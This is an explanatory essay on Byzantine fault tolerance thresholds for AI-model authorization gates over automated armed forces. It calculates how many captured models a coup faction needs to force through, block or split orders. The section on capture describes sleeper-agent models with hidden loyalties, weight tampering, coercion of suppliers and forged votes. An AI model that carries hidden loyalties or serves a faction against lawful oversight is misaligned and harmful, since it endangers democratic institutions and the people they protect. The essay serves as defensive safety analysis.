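# How many AI models must agree before force is used: Byzantine fault tolerance thresholds and the capture of models

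## What is a multi-model authorization rule, and what does it mean to capture a model?

A multi-model authorization rule is a proposed safeguard for automated armed forces. It lets weapons act on an order only after several separate AI models have examined the order and enough of them have approved it. It is meant to keep a small group from seizing power with forces that would otherwise obey whoever holds the controls. The theory of Byzantine agreement addresses how many approvals are enough. This branch of computer science studies how a group can decide reliably when some of its members are working against it.

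Suppose seven AI models vote on an order to deploy armed drones in the capital. Each model reads the same file, which contains the order, the name of the officer who issued it, and the legal ground the officer cites. The drones launch only if at least five models approve. The mechanism that counts the votes and releases the action is the *authorization gate*. It applies a *k-of-n rule*, under which an order passes when at least k of the n voting models approve it, here five of seven. Any set of models large enough to approve an order is a *quorum*.

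A *faction* is a group that tries to use or disable state force without lawful authority, and a *captured model* is one whose vote the faction controls, by whatever means. With five captured models, the faction can *force through* a wrongful order without anyone else's consent. With three, it can *block* a rightful one, such as an order sending loyal units to retake the parliament, because only four other models remain and five must agree. It might also try to *split* the forces by getting two conflicting orders approved for the same decision, so that some drones defend a building while others attack it. Designers write f for the number of captured models a design should withstand.

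### Why soldiers matter to the argument

A coup needs armed people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history. As evidence, it notes that mature democracies rarely see military coups or even attempts, which it attributes to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots that fully replace soldiers would remove this check, so a head of state or a general could order a coup without persuading anybody.

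This matters even if only part of the army is automated. Forethought cites a coup in Dahomey in 1967 that used 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 that used ten. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can win. Nobody in the military wants to be on the losing side of a fight with fellow soldiers, so each unit backs whoever it expects the others to back. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Davidson applied the same reasoning to machines. If 10% of the forces were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing during a constitutional crisis, he said, the 10% would be enough.

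This means that a gate can also fail dangerously by withholding approval. A faction that already has some armed force of its own may only need to keep the loyal drones grounded, which it can do by blocking approval, so a gate that is very hard to open helps it.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the ones that rely on military AI mostly assume wide deployment too. Deployment, at least, is progressing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The memo, dated November 30, 2026, calls for initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. Congress has yet to authorize the command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate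 available authorities" if legislation does not come. The command would be far from an army without soldiers, but it would put a great many machines under one commander.

### What people have proposed

Forethought recommends that governments distribute control over military AI so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Forethought also recommends that militaries develop their systems with AI from multiple independent projects, and that AI systems monitor each other. It warns in a footnote that separate contractors could still share a single point of failure if they all rely on one project's AI for design work. These recommendations point toward an authorization rule, but the report doesn't specify how many officials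 or models must agree, or what should happen when they don't.

On AXRP, Davidson suggested something closer to a cross-model gate, in which one company's AI could control a military robot and another company's AI could shut it down. Each could also audit the other for hidden loyalties. This is roughly a 2-of-2 rule. A faction would have to capture both models to keep the robot carrying out a wrongful order, and a hidden loyalty in one model gives little reason to suspect the same loyalty in the other. But the faction could stop the robot from carrying out a legitimate order by capturing either model.

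*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025), a paper from outside the literature on coups, proposes running critical decisions through 3f + 1 AI modules, where f is the number of faulty modules the system can withstand. To withstand one, the system has four modules, and at least three must agree. The ratio comes from the theory of Byzantine agreement, which deals with *Byzantine faults*, failures in which a participant may do anything, including telling different lies to different participants.

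All the modules receive the same input and work in isolation, so a faulty one can affect the outcome only through its vote. In the simplest version, a separate component counts the votes. For high-stakes uses, deVadoss and Artzt prefer a stronger version, in which one module proposes an action and the modules then send each other signed messages reporting what they received. This exchange exposes *equivocation*, which is when a module sends conflicting votes or messages to different recipients. The system executes the action only once a quorum has approved it. deVadoss and Artzt want the modules to differ as much as possible in algorithm, training data and hardware, and ideally to come from different vendors.

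They argue for all of this by analogy and illustration, and report no experiments. Their main precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose redundant flight computers could outvote one that disagreed. Their examples are self-driving cars, chat assistants, and drone swarms that must settle on a formation or a target to track. None of these concerns whether an armed force should obey an order. In the car example, four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. There is a fact about what the object is, and a better sensor would settle it, whereas the country's institutions may be fighting over whether a deployment in the capital is lawful.

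deVadoss and Artzt are frank about the weak spot. If a single flaw can flip more than f modules at once, the guarantee is void, and modules that share a bad objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They also count the cost: tolerating one fault can take four times the computation, and voting takes time. What they do not offer is a way to choose f. For a car, an engineer might estimate it from failure rates. A faction picks which models to attack and can keep going until it has enough, so past failure rates are a poor guide to how many it will get.

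A similar idea appears in civilian software. Google Research's *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus* (2026) describes a layer that can send high-risk tasks to several diverse models in parallel. If their answers conflict, the models may debate, and another model can act as judge. This seems sensible for office work, but on a weapons gate the judge would be the obvious model to capture, since its ruling would count for more than any single vote.

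### No known gate on force

No public record appears to exist of a government fielding or officially proposing a rule that makes force depend on agreement among several AI models. Recent designs for military AI leave the decision to a human instead. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, describes a coordinating AI agent that assigns subtasks to specialized agents. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect weapon systems. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) goes further and builds human authority into the system itself, so that staff can override a model without breaking the workflow and no model output can directly trigger the use of force.

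These are reasonable protections against a model that is wrong or that someone has tampered with, but they protect much less when the human who approves belongs to the faction. A multi-model gate is meant for that case, and a military can require both human approval and agreement among the models.

The United States has taken one step that would make a gate easier to build, though for other reasons. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defense and intelligence agencies to revise their procurement to rapidly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The stated concern was dependence on a single vendor and a supply chain that could be cut in wartime. The memorandum does not require the models to agree on anything. It also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, partly to ensure that AI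 systems "respect the chain of command".

A gate is hard to reconcile with that last phrase, because five-of-seven voting lets any three models, acting together, veto the commander in chief. Supporters would answer that soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and that the gate only restores a check that automation removes. But somebody has to decide beforehand what the models will treat as lawful. Forethought concedes that people may be reluctant to trust AI with this, especially when different authorities disagree about what the law requires. Davidson told AXRP that once a country has automated its military, it has already settled, on purpose or by accident, whom the military will support in a constitutional crisis. A gate still requires that choice, but it lets several developers make it separately, which is better than having one developer make it for everyone.

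### How a faction captures a model

The definition of a captured model looks only at who controls the vote, so quite different acts count as capture.

The most discussed way to capture a model is to plant a hidden loyalty during training. The model behaves normally and passes its security tests, then serves its hidden principal when it gets the chance. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely to plant such a loyalty, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do it. In 2025 it thought that doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very hard. It expected that to change as AI took over AI research, because an executive could then have the work done without human accomplices. One disloyal generation of models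 could also train the next to be disloyal, so a military that inspects only the finished model may be inspecting too late.

A faction can also alter a model's *weights* after training. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Someone with access to the stored files could change the weights after the model has passed its audit, or swap in another model. An audit therefore protects the gate only if the model that votes is the one the auditors examined.

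A faction could also capture models by threatening their supplier, which might then plant a loyalty it would never plant on its own account. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against a chief executive who secretly tampers with the voting models or switches them off. But because the approval comes from the government, the rule offers little protection if the faction includes senior officials. Those officials would also have leverage over suppliers, since companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies stand to lose their contracts. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, link that provision to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. The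 memorandum also requires that the use of AI respect the Constitution and civil liberties, so a faction that pressured suppliers in this way would be abusing it, but a gate has to be designed with such abuse in mind.

A faction can capture a model openly, without tampering with it. Forethought describes military systems that developers train to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. If the head of state leads the faction, such a model may vote as the faction wants.

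The last route is to bypass the model's judgment and falsify its vote. The gate receives a message that reads "approve" or "refuse", so whoever controls the machine that sends the message, or the cryptographic key that signs it, can report an approval that the model never gave. Hackers might do this to many voters at once if the machines run the same software. A faction that controls the machine that counts the votes doesn't need to capture any voters, whether k is five or seven.

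Persuading a model is different from capturing it. A coup leader might use an AI adviser to search for a legal loophole, or an invented emergency, that convinces honest models. Forethought takes this possibility seriously. A *mistaken approval* is a vote for a wrongful order by a model that nobody has captured. It needs separate treatment because audits and secure hardware do nothing to prevent it. Mistaken approvals also add to the votes of captured models. In the five-of-seven gate, a faction with four captured models needs only one honest model to misjudge the order.

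A faction can also capture several models at once. A *capture group* is a set of models that one act or one cause could capture together. The most obvious example is all the models from one supplier. If five of the seven models on the gate come from the same company, one disloyal or frightened executive there can give the faction the whole quorum.

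## Where does the rule of more than three times as many participants come from?

The formula 3f + 1, which deVadoss and Artzt apply to AI modules, comes from research on aircraft computers. In the late 1970s, engineers at the research institute SRI International were designing a system in which several processors would do the same work, so that the working ones could outvote a broken one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that surviving one fault takes four processors, and that surviving f faults takes at least 3f + 1. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could survive one fault.

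With three processors, two good ones can't always outvote one bad one, because the bad one can give them different answers. Suppose A, B and C vote on whether to attack. A votes to attack, B votes to retreat, and C, the bad processor, tells A "attack" and B "retreat". A counts two votes to one for attacking and B counts two to one for retreating, so they do opposite things even though both counted correctly.

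Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name by retelling it as a story about an army with traitors among its generals. Lamport thought another computer science puzzle, about philosophers around a dinner table, had received more attention than it deserved because it was told as a story. According to his note on the paper, the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

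The US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command partly funded the paper, and one of the paper's examples is a missile defense system with spare computing sites, in case a nuclear attack destroys some of them. The Command wanted its weapons to keep working when components failed. The paper does not address whether the person ordering their use had the authority to do so.

### The generals' problem

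Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors may do anything.

If every loyal general ends up with the same list of everyone's opinions, and they all apply the same method to the list, such as a majority vote, they will reach the same decision. So the task comes down to making sure that one general can send one value to all the others without a traitor spoiling it. Lamport and colleagues call the sender the commander and the receivers lieutenants, and they set two conditions:

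- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sends.

IC stands for "interactive consistency". When the commander is loyal, IC2 already guarantees IC1. When the commander is a traitor, IC1 requires only that the loyal lieutenants all do the same thing, whatever it is. To make a joint decision, each general takes a turn as commander and uses the procedure to send his opinion to the others. If AI models voted this way, each would be commander for its own vote, and IC1 would require all the honest models to record the same vote for it.

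### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Lamport and colleagues begin with what they call oral messages. The sender fully controls what such a message contains. The receiver knows who sent it, but if the message reports what somebody else said, the receiver has no proof that the report is true.

Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack anyway.

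Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal this time, and truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 again receives an order to attack and a report from Lieutenant 2 of an order to retreat, just as when Lieutenant 2 was lying. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart, and so has to attack in both.

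Lieutenant 2 has a similar problem. If a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 had lied about it, IC2 would have required Lieutenant 2 to retreat. The treacherous commander can make Lieutenant 2 receive the same messages, so Lieutenant 1 attacks while Lieutenant 2 retreats, which violates IC1. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the intuition that if B and C accuse each other without proof, A cannot decide whom to trust.

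Talking for longer doesn't help the lieutenants, because the traitor can keep deceiving them. A treacherous commander can go on treating Lieutenant 1 exactly as a loyal commander who ordered an attack would, while treating Lieutenant 2 as one who ordered a retreat would. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper, where they build the three situations message by message and show that the contradiction remains even with an infinite number of rounds.

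Three generals can't cope with one traitor, and a simulation extends this result to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a procedure for coping with two traitors. Three real generals could use it by each playing two of the six. The real commander would play the imaginary commander and one imaginary lieutenant, and each real lieutenant would play two imaginary lieutenants. One real traitor would control only two of the six parts, which the procedure tolerates, so all the imaginary lieutenants played by loyal generals would obey the same order. Each loyal real lieutenant could then obey that order too, and three generals would have coped with one traitor. Since they can't, the procedure for six can't exist either. The same argument works for any number of traitors f, because three real generals can divide 3f or fewer parts so that each plays at most f.

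Lamport and colleagues show that the problem remains even without exact agreement. They ask only that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time that a loyal commander sets. If three generals could manage that, they could use it to solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who ended up with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants would have times within ten minutes of each other, so one couldn't have 1:10 or earlier while the other had 1:50 or later. They would therefore always agree, which the earlier proof rules out.

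*Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on the work of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, describes how researchers found the same 3f + 1 bound in other problems, including clock synchronization and the "Byzantine Firing Squad" problem, in which all processes must act at the same moment. Lynch and colleagues eventually developed a general way to prove such limits and applied it to five problems at once.

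### Four generals can

With a fourth general, a short procedure is enough. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two which order arrived. Every lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from colleagues, and obeys the majority. A lieutenant treats a missing message as "retreat", and also retreats when there is no majority.

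The table shows two runs. In the first, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. In the second, the commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from commander | Reports from colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
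| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

When Lieutenant 3 lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two matching messages, the commander's order and the other loyal lieutenant's report. Both follow the majority and obey the commander, as IC2 requires. When the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. They therefore have the same three reports and make the same choice, so Lieutenant 2 attacks despite an order to retreat.

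But the traitor in the second run still brought about an attack. The procedure stopped the commander from dividing the army, but it wouldn't stop a commander from sending everyone a treacherous order to attack. The lieutenants don't consider whether attacking is a good idea. They can use their own judgment only if they take turns as commander to announce their opinions, then vote on the resulting list.

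To withstand more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on the reports they receive, then reports about those reports, and so on for f + 1 rounds. A single order takes 9 messages among four generals, 156 among seven, and 3,609 among ten, according to the formula in Imperial College London's lecture notes *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Later procedures need far fewer messages, but any procedure that has to work in the worst case still needs f + 1 rounds.

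### Signatures remove the limit, if messages arrive on time

The three generals failed because a lieutenant could lie about what the commander had said. Suppose every general signs his messages with a signature that nobody else can forge and everyone can check. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because it would need the commander's signature. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other and both see the conflict. They then apply a rule they fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict.

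With signatures, agreement becomes possible for any number of traitors, f. The generals countersign and forward each new order they receive. Agreement could fail only if an order reached a loyal lieutenant too late to pass on. Such an order must carry the signatures of f lieutenants as well as the commander's. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors too, so at least one of those f signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

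With signatures, participants can agree among themselves despite any number of traitors, but proving that agreement to outsiders requires an honest majority, and therefore at least 2f + 1 participants if f are traitors (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021). Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the same number for signed messages. A weapon that acts on the models' decision without taking part in their discussion is an outsider in this sense. Whether authorizing force requires more than three times as many models as traitors depends on how the weapon receives and counts the votes.

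The signature scheme must also suit the opponent. A simple scheme that makes accidental forgery unlikely is enough against random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues separately consider "malicious intelligence", and their example is a working processor that a person operates to disrupt the system, which is close to a captured model. The system needs cryptographic signatures against such an opponent. It must also number its messages, because an old signature stays valid and a faction could otherwise reuse last month's approval.

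This assumes that the participants can tell when a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues use a time limit, which requires a known maximum delivery time and clocks that agree to within a known error. If delivery takes at most two seconds and the clocks differ by at most one second, a lieutenant waits three seconds for a message with one signature and nine seconds for a message with three. After that, the lieutenant can conclude that the message was never sent or that a traitor held it back. With these time limits, a single loyal participant who sees a contradiction can warn everyone else before they act.

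### What changes when messages can be late

In a real network, especially in a war, nobody can be sure how long a message will take. A participant who hears nothing from another participant can't tell whether the other is dead, treacherous, or just slow.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how this affects the limit. Earlier research had shown that if no time limit ever holds, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault is one participant crashing. So they studied networks in which a maximum delay exists but nobody knows what it is, or in which a known maximum starts to hold only at some unknown moment. They describe this as a game against an adversary. In the first case, the designer has to publish the procedure before the adversary chooses the maximum delay.

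Under these conditions, the minimum goes back up to 3f + 1, even with signatures. The proof again uses three groups. If six models are supposed to withstand the capture of two of them, we can divide the six into pairs P, Q and R.

Suppose all six initially favor refusing an order, and pair R has crashed. P and Q can't wait for R forever, because a design that withstands two faults has to work with two members missing. They must also decide to refuse. They can't rule out that R is running normally, also favors refusal, and has a slow connection, and in that case the group would be unanimous and must not approve. Now suppose all six favor approval and pair P has crashed. By the same reasoning, Q and R approve.

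Suppose P favors refusal, R favors approval, and a faction has captured Q. The network delays all messages between P and R. Q behaves toward P exactly as it would if everyone favored refusal and R had crashed, and toward R exactly as it would if everyone favored approval and P had crashed. P therefore refuses the order and R approves it, so two captured models out of six have divided the four honest ones.

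Q's messages all carry genuine signatures. P and R could expose Q by comparing the messages they received, but both have decided by the time they can do so. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that the attack works only if the middle group can lie and the messages between the other two are late enough. A group can withstand the capture of just under half its members if messages arrive on time, or the crash of just under half if members cannot lie.

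A faction might find it fairly easy to cause the delay. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, warn against relying on time limits because flooding a network with traffic is generally easier than taking over a machine. Jamming a radio link is presumably easier too. A designer who relies on bounded delays to get by with fewer models is assuming that nobody will interfere with the communications, which is unrealistic in a coup.

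### How large a quorum must be

The same limit follows from counting votes, and this derivation is more useful for choosing k, the number of models that must approve. Suppose n models vote and a faction has captured f of them.

The captured models may stay silent, so the others have to be able to reach a decision without them. This means k can be at most n − f.

The group also has to avoid approving two conflicting orders. If a quorum of k models approves each order, there are 2k approvals from only n models, so at least 2k − n models must have approved both. An honest model never does this, provided that it remembers what it has already approved, but captured models will. The overlap must therefore be too large to consist only of captured models, so 2k − n must be at least f + 1.

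Putting in the largest k that the first condition allows, n − f, gives

2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

With exactly n = 3f + 1 models, k can be at most 2f + 1 under the first condition and must be at least 2f + 1 under the second, so k must equal 2f + 1.

| Models (n) | Captured (f) | Largest usable quorum (n − f) | Smallest overlap (2k − n) | Honest models sure to be in the overlap |
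|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The five-of-seven gate from the earlier example is therefore the standard arrangement for tolerating two captured models. If it required only four approvals, two approving groups could share just one model, and capturing that model could be enough to split the forces.

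Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains why f is subtracted several times when the faction has only f models. The group has to go ahead without f members, because those f might be captured and silent. But the silent members might instead be honest and slow, in which case all f captured models are among those that answered. The group can't tell these cases apart, so it has to be safe in both. If members could only crash and never lie, 2f + 1 members would be enough, with quorums of f + 1, because any two quorums would share at least one member that could be trusted to report truthfully what happened earlier.

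Pease and colleagues used a version of this overlap argument in 1980, and the survey *SoK* (2025) uses it for the same bound. Researchers have since turned to making agreement more efficient. For example, *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) reduces the amount of data that participants have to exchange, but when delays are uncertain, its procedures still work only if fewer than a third of participants are faulty.

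For almost two decades, most of this work was too slow for everyday use or relied on time limits that an attacker could break. In 1999, Castro and Liskov presented Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which keeps identical copies of a service on 3f + 1 machines. One machine, the primary, proposes the order in which to carry out requests. The others compare the proposals they received, which exposes a primary that sends conflicting ones. A machine carries out a request only after it has matching messages from 2f + 1 machines, and if the primary seems faulty, the others replace it. Late messages can stall the system but can't make honest machines disagree. The user accepts a result once f + 1 machines report it, since at least one must be honest. Liskov sums up the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". In tests with four and seven machines, a file system built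 this way ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary ones without copies. Castro and Liskov later added regular recovery, which periodically restores every machine, even if nobody suspects it. An attacker then has to take over more than f machines within a short window rather than over the system's whole life.

### Agreeing on a bad plan

Everything so far concerns agreement among honest participants, who can still all agree on something terrible. Before introducing IC1 and IC2, Lamport and colleagues set two broader goals: that all loyal generals decide on the same plan, and that a few traitors can't make them adopt a bad one. They call the second goal "hard to formalize" because it would require saying precisely what a bad plan is, which they do not attempt.

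"The Byzantine Generals Problem" settles for a majority vote on the generals' opinions. A small number of traitors can then change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable for generals outside a city wall, who might sensibly favor either attacking or retreating, but much less reasonable for an order to deploy armed drones against a parliament. If four honest models think the order is unlawful and three think it is lawful, deploying the drones would still be a coup despite the close vote.

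The later theory guarantees little more about the quality of a decision. Dwork and colleagues require that if all participants start with the same value, they must decide on that value. If they start with different values, they may reach either outcome, as long as they all reach the same one.

The procedure also cannot repair bad information. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty input device supplies a meaningless value, their solution can only make every processor use the same meaningless value. For missile defense, they propose having several radars as well as several computers. In an authorization gate, the input is the file on the order. If the faction wrote that file, all seven models may reason carefully from the same false facts.

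According to Lamport and colleagues, majority voting makes a computer reliable on the assumption that all nonfaulty processors also produce the same output when they get the same input. Flight computers satisfy this assumption, but AI models do not. PBFT relies on it too, since its machines run services that always give the same result for the same sequence of requests. When the assumption holds, a processor that disagrees with the majority is probably broken. Models from different suppliers can reach different conclusions from the same file about whether an order is lawful, even if none has been captured, so a lone dissenter may be captured, mistaken, or the only one that is right. The count of f therefore does not include mistaken approvals.

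## How many models must a faction capture to force an order through, and how many to block one?

A designer who has chosen f can calculate how large a quorum must be. If n and k are already set, the same calculation in reverse gives the number of models a faction must capture to force an order through or to block one. The numbers below assume that honest models judge every order correctly, since a mistaken approval would make it easier to force an order through.

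### The three counts

To force a wrongful order through, the faction needs k approvals. No honest model will supply one, so the faction must capture k models.

If an order needs approval from k of n models, a faction that wants to block a rightful order must leave fewer than k models that will approve it. If the faction captures c models and they all refuse, the n − c honest models still approve. The order fails if n − c is at most k − 1, so the faction must capture at least n − k + 1 models.

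To split the forces, a faction needs a quorum of k of the n models for each of two conflicting orders. Any two quorums share at least 2k − n models, and each shared model must sign both orders. An honest model signs at most one order per decision, so the faction must capture at least 2k − n models.

The table gives the number of captured models that each aim requires, for every k from a bare majority to unanimity.

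| Models (n) | Approvals required (k) | Captured to force through | Captured to block | Captured to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

In the row for five approvals out of seven, suppose the models are A to G and the faction has captured A, B, C and D. Those four approve its order to arrest the members of parliament, but E, F and G refuse, so the order fails. If the faction also captures E, the order has five approvals and passes, even though F and G still refuse.

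If the faction holds only A and B, a rightful order to retake the parliament still passes, with exactly the votes it needs. Once the faction also holds C, the order fails by one vote.

Capturing A, B and C is also enough to cause a split, in which two conflicting orders are both approved. Suppose one order tells the drones around the parliament to hold their positions tonight and another tells them to return to base, and either could be lawful. The faction arranges for D and E to see the order to hold first, and for F and G to see the order to return first. D and E sign the order to hold, F and G sign the order to return, and A, B and C sign both, so each order has five valid approvals. If the faction held only A and B, the five honest models would supply at most five signatures and the two captured models four, one short of the ten that two orders need.

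The number for splitting is a minimum, and it is enough only if honest models supply the remaining signatures. If all the honest models would refuse one of the two orders, the faction needs k captured models to get that order approved.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) derives the same limits for AI agents that approve changes to computer systems, such as giving an account more permissions. If honest agents make no mistakes, a rule withstands f captured models when k > f, k ≤ n − f and 2k − n > f. This means f must be smaller than every number in the rule's row of the table. Five-of-seven withstands two captured models because its smallest number is three. Seven-of-seven withstands none because any one model can block an order.

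Their conditions also depend on honest models signing only once per decision. Without that rule, a faction might be able to split the forces without capturing any models, by submitting two conflicting orders that the same honest models consider lawful. He and Yu treat two approvals as conflicting only if they are for the same position in a log, so honest models may sign both orders if the faction can enter the second under a new position. Somebody therefore has to define in advance which orders belong to the same decision, which is harder for troop movements than for log entries.

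### What a higher threshold costs

The numbers for forcing through and for blocking always sum to the same total:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

Raising k by one therefore means a faction must capture one more model to force an order through, but one fewer to block it. With k = 6 on a seven-model gate, a faction must capture six models to force an order through but only two to block it.

Adding a model raises the sum of the forcing and blocking thresholds by one, and the designer has to decide which of the two goes up. If a five-of-seven gate becomes five-of-eight, forcing an order through still takes five captured models and blocking one takes four instead of three, but splitting takes two instead of three. If the gate becomes six-of-eight, forcing takes six, blocking still takes three, and splitting takes four.

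Each additional required approval raises the number of models a faction must capture to cause a split by two and lowers the number it must capture to block an order by one. Both numbers can exceed f only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

### Why a faction may only want to block

A faction with soldiers of its own may only need to keep the automated forces idle. *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, a chapter of Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, describes this as central to the plot. Plotters have to win over some of the state's armed forces and neutralize the rest before the coup begins. After that they need speed, because a delay gives units time to assemble, and units that were waiting to see who would win may choose a side. The faction therefore doesn't have to block the gate for long, and one night might be enough. An investigator could work out the next day which models had refused and why, but the faction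 might already control the investigation.

The same chapter gives an example of how blocking can help either side. In 1917, Russia's railway union defeated General Kornilov's attempted coup by refusing to run the trains meant to carry his soldiers to Petrograd, then the capital. After the Bolsheviks seized power there later that year, Kerensky, the head of the government they had overthrown, took refuge with troops under a commander named Krasnov. The union threatened to strand those troops too unless Kerensky negotiated with the Bolsheviks, who had no intention of negotiating seriously. The same power to stop trains that had defeated Kornilov's coup now helped protect the Bolsheviks' coup. An authorization gate would likewise favor whichever side already has forces in place over the side that needs authorization to move them.

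The South Korean coup of December 12, 1979 shows how much a commander's hesitation can help plotters. Officers loyal to Major General Chun Doo-hwan seized the army's chief of staff. Command passed automatically to his deputy, who was slow to decide whether to call in troops against them. The commander of the capital's garrison wanted to fight, but his subordinates betrayed him, and the coup succeeded. The plotters did not need the deputy to join them, and in an automated force, a few captured models could cause the same delay.

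Many rulers try to protect themselves from coups by *counterbalancing*, which means dividing armed power among rival organizations, such as the regular army, a presidential guard and a militarized police. *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, an interview from Hamilton College, explains that the additional forces report to the regime separately from the military and have access to the places a coup would target, so that they might intercept it. De Bruin (2018) studied this in *Preventing Coups d’état*, using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers an incentive to resist, and less because it made it hard for the forces to coordinate. If counterbalancing works mainly through resistance, a government that automates both its army and its presidential guard and puts them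 behind one gate loses much of the benefit, because a faction that blocks the gate stops both from resisting.

Blocking is also easier than the table suggests. To force an order through, the faction must make each captured model send an approval, but it can block one just by keeping approvals from arriving, for example by cutting a cable, jamming a radio link or switching off a data center. On a five-of-seven gate, a faction with one captured model could block an order by disconnecting two honest ones.

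### The cheapest models go first

Some models are harder to capture than others, since one supplier may guard its weights closely while another lets hundreds of employees copy them. A faction that can choose will start with the easiest models, so forcing an order through takes the total effort of capturing the k easiest. Splitting takes the total effort of capturing the 2k − n easiest. Blocking takes at most the total effort of capturing the n − k + 1 easiest, because disabling a model may take less effort than capturing it.

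Suppose, for illustration, that the seven models would cost a faction $2 million, $3 million, $3 million, $5 million, $9 million, $20 million and $40 million to capture. If five of the seven must approve an order, the faction can force one through by capturing the five cheapest, for 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 9 = $22 million, or block one by capturing the three cheapest, for 2 + 3 + 3 = $8 million. If it can put any model out of action for $500,000, blocking an order costs only $1.5 million.

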